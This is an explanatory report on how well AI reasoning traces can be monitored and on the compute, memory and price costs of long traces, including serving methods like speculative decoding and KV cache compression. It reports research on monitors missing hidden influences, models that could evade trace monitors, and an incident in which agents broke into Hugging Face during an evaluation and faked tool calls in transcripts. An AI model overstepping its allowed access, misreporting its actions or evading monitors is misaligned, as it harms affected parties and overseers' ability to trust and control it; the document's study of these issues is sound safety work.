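# The efficiency cost of transparent AI reasoning: whether readable reasoning can be made cheap enough to deploy

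## Reasoning traces and what makes them useful to an overseer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. An answer of a hundred tokens therefore takes about a hundred runs, called forward passes, one after another. Reading a prompt is quicker because the model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel.

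A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called a reasoning trace or, in much of the literature, a chain of thought (CoT). Researchers first obtained such text by asking ordinary models to think step by step. Developers now train for it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of text that tended to lead to good final answers. The best-known argument for reading traces comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They point out that this kind of training rewards only the answer, so a trace may contain things that training has discouraged in answers, such as an intention to cheat. This is why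 traces interest overseers, although developers wanted them because they make models better at hard problems.

### How a trace carries a calculation

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack during a forward pass, and later tokens can draw on what the lower layers computed for earlier ones. Information returns to the bottom only through the token produced at the top, which becomes input to the next pass. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack can fit must therefore pass at some point through the written reasoning trace, which Korbak and colleagues describe as the model's working memory.

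A small problem makes this concrete. It comes from iGSM, a synthetic collection of grade-school word problems that Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used because a program can check every line of a solution. Numbers in iGSM wrap around at 23, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The prompt gives some facts in scrambled order. A manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. A manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. An estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh contain? The trace runs as follows:

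- ilea per manatee: w = 18
- manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
- organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which wraps to 16
- organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which wraps to 14

The answer is 14, and the walruses don't affect it. By the last line, the model doesn't need to recalculate 21 and 16 because both numbers are already in the text.

### Readable, faithful, monitorable

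"Transparent" can mean at least three things when applied to a model that produces such lines, and a trace can be transparent in one sense but not another. Many researchers call these models transparent without separating the senses. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed on chains of thought treated them as a way of making a model interpretable. The share was higher in fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

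A trace is readable if a person can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade traces from zero to four on legibility, and separately on coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same output. On hard problems they had solved, five reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. However, a trace can get full marks for legibility even if its argument is muddled, as long as a reader can follow it.

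A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects what determined the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) write that for a single step to be faithful, the network's internal activity must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output. Nobody can yet read a network's computation well enough to check this directly, so researchers use indirect tests. The most common is to plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it when the answer changes.

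Monitorability is a more practical notion. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor may be a person but is usually another model.

The manatee problem shows how a readable trace can mislead. Suppose the fourth line had been A + w instead of Q + w. Both A and Q equal 21, so the sum and the final answer would still be right, but the line would add manatees to ilea. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models only on correct traces, then tested them on longer problems than any in training. On the hardest of these, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because of this kind of mix-up. Such a trace is not a valid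 derivation, though it could still be faithful if the network made the same mix-up internally.

An unfaithful trace can also show an overseer that a model did not solve a problem itself. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a toy example. A model is given a problem it cannot solve and a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. Its trace attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, digresses, then adds 7 and ends at 23. The dream story is false, but a reader can still see that the model did not solve the problem. In METR's actual experiment, OpenAI's o3 judged the traces. It saw the problem, the trace and the output but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions.

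Li and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which the reader was the weak point and making the trace more faithful would not have helped. They asked models to analyse computer code for security holes and found some evidence, though only suggestive, that the stated reasoning mattered. Suppressing an internal signal tied to one reasoning step changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the answer and even a reference answer, and asked it to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the main model, the jury got 42% of the grades right, when answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. In one case it accepted a confident explanation of how null characters caused a memory overflow, which two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

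### Putting a number on monitorability

Any score for monitorability thus belongs to a pair, a model and its monitor. OpenAI's evaluations use one called g-mean squared. In its simplest form it is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor that flags everything scores zero despite its perfect detection rate. One that flags at random averages at most 0.25. METR's detector scores about 0.955 by the same calculation.

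False alarms can offset much of the gain from a higher detection rate. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares prompts that nudge a model implicitly with prompts that nudge it explicitly. In one setting, the explicit version increased the detection rate by 11 points, but g-mean squared rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because the monitor also raised more false alarms.

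Tests with planted hints need a correction because some runs would have given the hinted answer without the hint, and nobody can tell which ones. Suppose a model gives that answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. Then the hint caused at least two thirds of the hinted answers (0.4 divided by 0.6). If the monitor flags half of all hinted answers, the corrected detection rate is 0.5 divided by 0.67, or 0.75. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that this corrected rate is an upper bound on the share of hint-influenced answers that the monitor catches.

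### Why hard tasks leave evidence

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a trace. The first is propensity, meaning that models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. The second, on which their argument relies more, is necessity. If a task takes more serial steps than a forward pass can perform, some of the work has to appear in the text, and people can usually understand it because models learn from human writing. Korbak and colleagues think many of the gravest risks, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would require that kind of extended planning.

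On an easy task, the network can reach the answer within a single pass, so the steps it then writes may have no influence on the result. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested this by taking correct solutions from the model Gemma-2-9B, corrupting one step, deleting everything after it and having the model continue from there. If the written step mattered, the error should reach the answer. It did so in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On the arithmetic problems, the model mostly continued as if the corrupted step were not there.

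Those three figures exaggerate the difference a little, because the arithmetic problems had altered numbers and the others had misleading statements. But when Jia and Mu also altered numbers in hard multistep arithmetic, the errors reached the answer 64.5% of the time.

METR's tests with clues support the same conclusion. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. When the clues were simple, models often didn't mention them. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) reports a similar divide across 11 models from six families.

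The argument from necessity has a gap, which Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) identify in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. A task may require a trace even though the particular thing an overseer cares about does not. In their example, a model making a medical diagnosis must first convert laboratory values into familiar units, which takes written steps. The patient's age can then change the diagnosis within a single pass, without appearing in the trace. Their experiments used a hard diagnosis task and included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the traces almost never acknowledged either. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes dependable again once the property itself takes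 many consecutive steps to work through, which would fit METR's results, but they did not test this. Task difficulty is therefore only a rough guide for an overseer, because a bias can affect the answer in very few steps, while a plan to evade detection probably needs more.

Korbak and colleagues concede much of this, and their title describes monitoring as a "fragile" opportunity. They claim that some reasoning must appear, but allow that the incriminating part might stay hidden behind harmless-looking text. Some dangerous acts may take little reasoning. Models may learn to disguise what they write, training that rewards short traces may cut out important steps, and new architectures may move the reasoning into hidden states.

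Some of that fragility has since become visible. In September 2026, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* described a design that saves computation and leaves part of the reasoning unwritten. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's trace monitors under adversarial conditions, though the finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them.

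### Who reads traces

Users mostly want to know whether to trust an answer, and a short, clear account may be enough for that. Often they see only a summary or an explanation written for them. Li and colleagues warn that each step away from the raw trace can remove hedges, backtracking and self-correction. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, monitors that saw only the user-facing response did much worse than monitors that saw the trace. Korbak and colleagues nonetheless decline to recommend showing raw traces to users, because developers might then come under pressure to train the traces to look safe.

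To support a claim about a system, an auditor needs raw traces and a fair baseline. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a monitor correctly identified in all 22 cases whether a false appeal to authority had swayed the model, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. The test therefore gave no evidence that the trace had added anything.

Incident investigators need complete, unaltered records. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes they sometimes took a while to notice, and they estimate they used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Most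 transcripts were missing small pieces, and about 7% contained tool calls that OpenAI's agents had faked.

Only automatic monitors could, in principle, read every trace while there is still time to act. They must receive the text promptly, and their false alarm rate must be low if a person has to handle each alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that a higher rate is acceptable if the system can easily discard a suspicious response and generate another.

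All of these readers depend on tokens that somebody has to pay for, and the tokens that help the model may not be the ones that help the reader. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces with a tenth of the tokens shuffled, it solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, against 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces, although none of its own traces passed the checker. With 30% shuffled, accuracy fell to 27.8%, so order still matters. Zaman (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that larger token budgets made models far more likely to mention a hint they had used, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Which of a trace's tokens improve performance, which help oversight, and can developers get either benefit for less money?

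## What a long reasoning trace costs in compute, time and money

A language model reads text far faster than it writes it, and it has to write every word of a reasoning trace. Much of the cost of readable reasoning comes from this difference in speed, which has more to do with moving data inside the computer than with arithmetic.

### Prefill and decode

Engineers call the reading phase prefill. The model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and processes all the lists in parallel, layer by layer. Each layer uses a token's list to compute three more, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the results into proportions, and adds up the corresponding values in those proportions. This operation, called attention, lets each token draw on earlier ones. The layer then does further arithmetic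 on the result before passing it on. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute the probabilities for the first new token.

The software stores every token's keys and values, for every layer, in the KV cache. Decode, the writing phase, starts once the software has picked the first new token. The model processes that token by itself, layer by layer. Each layer computes the token's query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the keys there. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Even with the cache, it has to process new tokens one after another.

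The amount of arithmetic per token is about the same in both phases. A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token. In many large models, called mixtures of experts, only some of the parameters are active for any one token.

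Take a model with 64 layers and 32 billion parameters, all of them active. It needs about 64 billion operations per token, plus attention, which grows with the context because each new query has to meet every earlier key. Suppose each layer runs 64 attention operations in parallel, called query heads, on lists of 128 numbers. Comparing a query with a key takes a multiplication and an addition for each number, and adding in the value takes two more. Each token already in the context therefore adds

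4 × 64 layers × 64 query heads × 128 = 2,097,152 operations

to the cost of the next one. By the 20,000th token of a trace, attention takes about 42 billion operations, two thirds as many as the parameters do. Over the whole trace, leaving the prompt aside, the parameters account for 1.28 quadrillion operations and attention for 0.42 quadrillion. A trace of 40,000 tokens would double the first number and quadruple the second, which makes it about 2.5 times as much work.

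Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip still commonly used for comparison, can perform almost a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, it would finish the trace's 1.7 quadrillion operations in under two seconds. But at 60 tokens a second, the trace takes 333 seconds, or about 5.5 minutes.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move numbers from its memory to its arithmetic units, explains most of the gap. At two bytes per parameter, the example model's weights take up 64 gigabytes (GB), and the chip has to read all of them on every pass. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so a pass takes at least 19 milliseconds, which caps the speed at about 52 tokens a second however fast the arithmetic is. The chip performs about one operation for each byte it reads, though it could perform nearly 300. During prefill, the chip can read the weights once for all the tokens in the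 prompt, so it could process a 2,000-token prompt in about 0.13 seconds at best. Writing 2,000 tokens at 60 a second takes more than half a minute.

### The memory behind each trace

Operators put the idle arithmetic to use by batching, which means running each decode pass for many users at once. The chip then reads the weights once for everybody. It still has to read each user's KV cache separately, and the caches grow with every token:

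bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values in a layer. In many models, several query heads share one set, which keeps the cache small. If the example model has 8 KV heads and stores each number in 2 bytes, the cache takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token. A 20,000-token trace from one user's attempt at one problem then takes about 5.2 GB, or a twelfth of the space the whole model takes.

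A machine with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, and the model's weights leave 576 GB of that free. If nothing else needs the space, the machine can serve 109 users at once with full 20,000-token traces, or almost 4,400 with 500-token answers. The short answers also finish sooner, in about eight seconds instead of five and a half minutes. A long trace takes up 40 times as much memory for 40 times as long, so it uses 1,600 times as much of the machine, measured as memory multiplied by time.

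Memory bandwidth lowers the limit again. At 60 tokens a second, each pass must finish within 16.7 milliseconds, and eight H100s can read at most about 447 GB in that time. After reading the weights, they have time to read about 73 full caches. Bigger batches don't make reading the caches more efficient, because attention performs only about eight operations for each byte of cache it reads, however many users there are. An operator can serve more people by slowing everyone's output, or charge more to give fewer people faster output.

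The figure of 73 is an idealisation. Real systems reach only part of the peak bandwidth, but users are normally at different points in their traces, so the average cache is about half its final size and the limit roughly doubles. Operators can also shrink or share the cache without changing the text. Newer hardware helps too, and it has improved faster for this kind of work than its raw computing capacity suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's recent findings, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

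Published energy measurements for the leading commercial models are scarce, but the example allows a rough estimate. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts. At that power, it uses 0.93 kilowatt-hours in 333 seconds, or about 13 watt-hours for each of 73 traces. The figure is about half that if the users are spread evenly through their traces. Idle capacity and cooling would raise it, and a frontier model may well need more. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 13 watt-hours cost about 0.13 cents. Customers pay far more than that for a trace, so electricity can only be a small part of the price.

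### What providers charge

Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At the output price, a 20,000-token trace costs 80 cents. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a comparable open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), so a trace of the same length costs 20 cents. Both companies charge five times as much for output as for input. A 2,000-token prompt would add only 1.6 cents with Fable and 0.4 cents with Kimi.

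Anthropic charges double its standard prices for a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. Moonshot also charges double for a version that is two to three times as fast, except for cached input. At these prices, the example trace would cost $1.60 from Anthropic and 40 cents from Moonshot.

Users who download the weights still have to pay for the hardware that generates the trace. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of more than four of the eight-chip machines described above. Someone who owns such hardware avoids Moonshot's margin but saves money only if the machines are kept busy.

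Twenty thousand tokens is a realistic length for a reasoning trace on a hard problem. Artificial Analysis' benchmark page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a speed of 103 tokens a second at the highest reasoning effort and a wait of 232 seconds before the answer begins. If the model spends nearly all of that wait reasoning, it writes about 24,000 tokens before answering. Agents produce much more, because they reason, use a tool, read the result and reason again, often many times. Some of the transcripts that METR read after the Hugging Face break-in were millions of tokens long.

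Artificial Analysis also reports what each model costs to run on its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks that the firm revises often. The table draws on the Fable page and on three others from Artificial Analysis: *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The output totals cover the whole index and include answers as well as reasoning.

| Model | Index version | Price per million tokens, input / output | Total output tokens | Cost per task |
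|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0.1 | $8 / $40 | 275 million | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.3.2 | $4 / $20 | 260 million | $5.98 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.3.2 | $2 / $10 | 150 million | $2.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.1.1 | $10 / $50 | 42 million | $1.67 |

Only the Opus and Kimi rows are comparable, because they share an index version. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest cost in the table, but its figure comes from an older and easier set of tests. By late September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gave Astra's cost per task as $3.26, almost twice the figure in the table.

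The cost per task is an average weighted by each benchmark's share of the index, not the cost of a typical question. Long agent tasks have a large share. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, 70 scientific research tasks together count for 15% of the index, while 1,000 exam questions count for 10%. This helps explain how Fable 5.2 could average 44 minutes and more than $26 per task.

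The share of such a bill that pays for reasoning depends partly on how much of the input is discounted. Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens during the tests, about a hundred for every output token. An agent's software typically resends the task's history to the model at each step, and the provider charges much less for the part still in its cache, 98% less in Fable's case. The input would have cost about $226,000 at full price, or about $4,500 if all of it had qualified for the discount, compared with $11,000 for the output.

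Artificial Analysis gives a total bill for two of the other models, which allows a better estimate. Opus 5.5 cost $8,708 to test, and its 260 million output tokens at $20 per million account for $5,200 of that, or 60%. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives $2,100 out of $3,013, or 70%. Those shares limit how much a developer could save by shortening traces. Even with no reasoning at all, customers would still pay for the answers, the tool commands and the first reading of every document. They might save a little more on input if earlier reasoning would otherwise have stayed in the context for the model to read again.

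### Why the price per token misleads

The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, which varies widely between models. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro and wrote 73% more tokens on the same tests. Its cost per task was 2.8 times as high. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it writes long traces. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot took nearly an hour per task on a test of office work and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

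OpenAI's recent releases show that a model with a higher price per token can cost much more on some tasks and about the same on others. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged 2.5 times as much per token as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares the two models at their highest effort. On the Intelligence Index, Astra wrote about 10% fewer tokens than Sol and cost 75% more per task. On a separate index of coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol, so it cost about the same, and it scored two points higher.

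The 75% figure also shows that output tokens alone are a poor guide to cost. With prices 2.5 times as high and 10% fewer output tokens, Astra should have cost 125% more. OpenAI had raised every price by the same factor, so Astra must have saved on input as well, perhaps by taking fewer steps.

Later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol at the same list price. It wrote 10% to 30% more tokens, but its cost per task fell by 31%, from $1.05 to $0.72. OpenAI had raised the discount on cached input from 90% to 95%, which halved the price of rereading, and agents reread a lot. A model can therefore write a longer trace and still be cheaper to use. Measuring the cost of keeping reasoning readable requires comparing whole tasks, including the input, at the same level of performance.

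### Falling prices and rising bills

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, that cost fell 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Their most striking example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question.

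How fast the cost falls depends on the subject and on how long a given level of performance has been available. Roodman and Bye found that it fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

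Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work by Epoch AI, which estimated that token prices for a given level of performance fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and another study, which found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, estimates about 30-fold using Artificial Analysis' cost per task. Prices are clearly falling, but 13 is best taken as a mid-range figure for a few benchmarks.

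All of these are prices, which can fall for reasons other than efficiency. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies run at a loss with investors' money, so part of the decline may come from a subsidy. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

The cost of reaching a benchmark score can fall because tokens get cheaper or because a model needs fewer of them, so a 13-fold annual fall in that cost does not mean that a 20,000-token trace gets 13 times cheaper every year. An overseer may have less to read if the model uses fewer tokens, but not if only the price per token falls, and you can't tell from the cost of the score alone which of these happened.

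Lower token prices may explain one recent drop in cost per task. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol's list prices are $2 and $10, a fifth of Astra's $10 and $50. Cached input is probably discounted further, from $1.00 per million tokens for Astra to $0.10 for Sol, if OpenAI kept the discount it gave GPT-6.1 Sol. With some tokens at 20% of the old price and others at 10%, the total could easily fall to 15% without the model writing any less. Sol's traces may therefore be as long as Astra's, though the saving doesn't prove it. Sol is also not as good as Astra at everything. It scored three points lower than its own predecessor on the coding index, largely because it more often left key facts out of its answers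 to questions about code.

Total spending on computing has risen even as individual tasks have become cheaper. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include training as well as inference, so they overstate spending on reasoning traces, but they suggest that computation will remain a significant cost even if prices keep falling.

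Total spending on inference is the number of tasks multiplied by the cost of each. If the cost of a task falls to a thirteenth and people run 20 times as many, spending rises by 54%. When greater efficiency in using a resource increases total consumption of it, economists call this the Jevons paradox. Demand for AI seems to respond this way. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared.

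A doubling of regular users could not by itself offset a 13-fold fall in prices. The rest of the offset has to come from heavier use and from a change in what people buy. The 13-fold figure applies to customers who are content with last year's performance, but many want the newest model and give it longer jobs. Developers therefore still have an incentive to cut tokens. Trimming a tenth from a larger inference bill saves more money, even if each trace costs less than it did the year before.

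## Serving methods that cut the cost and leave the text unchanged

An operator can also cut costs by making each token cheaper, without reducing the number of tokens. Some methods are exact, meaning that every possible trace remains as probable as before, so they can't weaken a monitor that reads the traces. Others are approximate. They slightly change the numbers inside the network, which can lead to a different trace over 20,000 tokens.

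| Method | What it reduces | Same output distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | Reads of the weights per token | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Prefix caching | Repeated prefill | Yes, if the stored cache is complete |
| Speculative decoding | Reads of the weights and the KV cache per token | Yes, with the right acceptance rule |
| KV cache compression | Memory and bandwidth for the cache | No |
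| Sparse attention | Cache reads and attention arithmetic | No |
| Linear attention | Growth of the cache | No |
| Quantization | Bytes per stored number, sometimes arithmetic | No |

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding relies on the fact that a model can read several tokens in one pass but can write only one. It works as follows:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, say four.
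2. The large model reads all four in a single pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software goes through the drafts in order, accepting or rejecting each one. At the first rejection, it discards the rest and draws a replacement. If all four pass, it draws a fifth token from the large model's probabilities.

Each pass of the large model therefore yields between one and five tokens. Let p and q be the probabilities that the large model and the draft model, respectively, assign to a token. The software accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q), so it can choose only tokens to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the draft model does. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) proved in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that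 the result has exactly the large model's distribution, however bad the draft model is.

Suppose only three words could come next:

| Next word | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Drafted and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| but | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| wait | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "so" too often, and the software rejects two sevenths of those proposals. It splits the freed 0.2 of probability equally between "but" and "wait", because the draft model gave each 0.1 too little. Each word's final probability then matches the large model's.

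The replacement rule is essential to keeping the text unchanged. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a simpler variant, also widely used, draws the replacement from p itself and is only approximate. In the example, it would raise the probability of "so" to 0.6 and lower that of "wait" to 0.14, making the trace more like what the draft model would write. An auditor therefore needs to ask a company that uses speculative decoding which version it uses.

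The saving depends on how often the software accepts a draft. Suppose it accepts each one with a constant probability a, and the draft length is g. A pass always yields one token. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on, which adds up to

expected tokens per pass = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8, as in the example, and g = 4, this is about 3.4. If a run of the draft model takes 5% as long as a run of the large one, the four draft runs add 20% to the time each round takes, and the speedup is about 2.8. Leviathan and colleagues measured a two- to threefold speedup on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, for translation and summarization.

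### When drafting stops paying

Speculative decoding saves time by doing more arithmetic. In the example, the large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, so it does about 49% more work per token. The extra work adds little time if the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but on a heavily loaded machine they may already be busy with other users' tokens.

Long traces leave more spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts than short answers do. When the eight-chip machine described earlier serves 73 users with full 20,000-token traces, each pass takes 16.7 milliseconds to read memory, while checking five positions for every user needs only about 5 milliseconds of arithmetic at full speed. With 500-token answers, the machine could read the caches of about 2,900 users in the same time. But the arithmetic for that many users would take about 24 milliseconds even without drafts,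 so rejected drafts would slow everyone down.

Measurements show the same limit, but at different batch sizes. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions in vLLM, a widely used serving program. On grade-school mathematics, the speedup for one model fell from 1.73× to 1.21× as the batch grew from 1 to 128. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods on a coding agent and found that they became slower than ordinary decoding once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. Depending on the method, 53% to 89% of the drafted tokens were rejected. Wang and colleagues cut rejections to 26% and reached speedups of up to 2.02× by drafting only from earlier text in the same part of the agent's workflow.

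Liu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.64x to 1.80x for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using a trained drafting module on reasoning tasks with moderate batches. Copying phrases from earlier in the text instead gave speedups of 1.50x to 1.58x. Copying works well because long traces often reuse the same variables, equations and phrases.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference*, designed a version of speculative decoding for when the KV cache is the bottleneck. With 128 users and outputs of 8,192 tokens, reading the cache took over 70% of the time per step. Their system drafts tokens with the large model itself but reads only the most important part of the cache, then checks the drafts against all of it. It generated up to 2.13 times as many tokens per second as vLLM without changing the output distribution.

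*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses to draft tokens in its own models. The method schedules the checking according to how confident the system is in each draft, which should reduce the work wasted on rejected drafts.

### Batching and prefix caching

Batching lets users' requests share each read of the model's weights, so it works best when the batch stays full. Modern serving programs add a new request as soon as another finishes, because waiting for the longest trace in a batch would leave much of the machine idle. Reasoning makes scheduling harder because nobody knows in advance how long a trace will be or how much memory to reserve for it.

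Sharing a machine can change the text because computers round numbers, and the batch size can change the order in which a chip adds them up. With exact arithmetic, it would have no effect. When Liu and colleagues gave a model the same prompts at different batch sizes, without drafting and always taking the most probable token, the average answer length varied between 674 and 737 tokens. They found no consistent drift towards longer or shorter answers, so rounding probably doesn't favour any particular kind of text. But an investigator who reruns a prompt may not get the same trace. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on an earlier family of models, describes software that avoids this by making each result independent of the batch.

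Prefix caching keeps the KV cache of text the model has already processed, so a later request that begins with the same text can skip that part of prefill. It can't speed up the writing of a new trace. It mainly benefits agents, and it makes the discounts on cached input possible, though those discounts are prices and don't show how much computation the provider saves.

Stored caches also take up space, and some systems give up exactness to shrink them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which every layer keeps detailed entries for a short window of recent tokens. Rebuilding those entries exactly would mean reprocessing one window of text for each of the model's 40 layers. DeepSeek reprocesses a single window instead and reports negligible loss of performance. Together with other changes, this cut the stored cache to about an eighth the size of the previous model's.

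### Compressing the KV cache

Compression methods fit more traces on a machine by deleting cache entries that seem unimportant (eviction) or by storing every entry with fewer bits. *LongFlow* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports generating up to 11.8 times as many tokens per second with 80% of the cache removed and little loss of accuracy. *BeaconKV* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 5.8 times less memory use and over 4.3 times the throughput.

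Eviction is difficult because it requires predicting which cache entries the model will need later. Most methods score an entry by how much the latest tokens attend to it. Kim and colleagues found that this fails on long traces, because some steps return to distant passages, such as a plan written near the beginning. If the plan has been evicted, the model can't use it, even though a person can still read it in the text.

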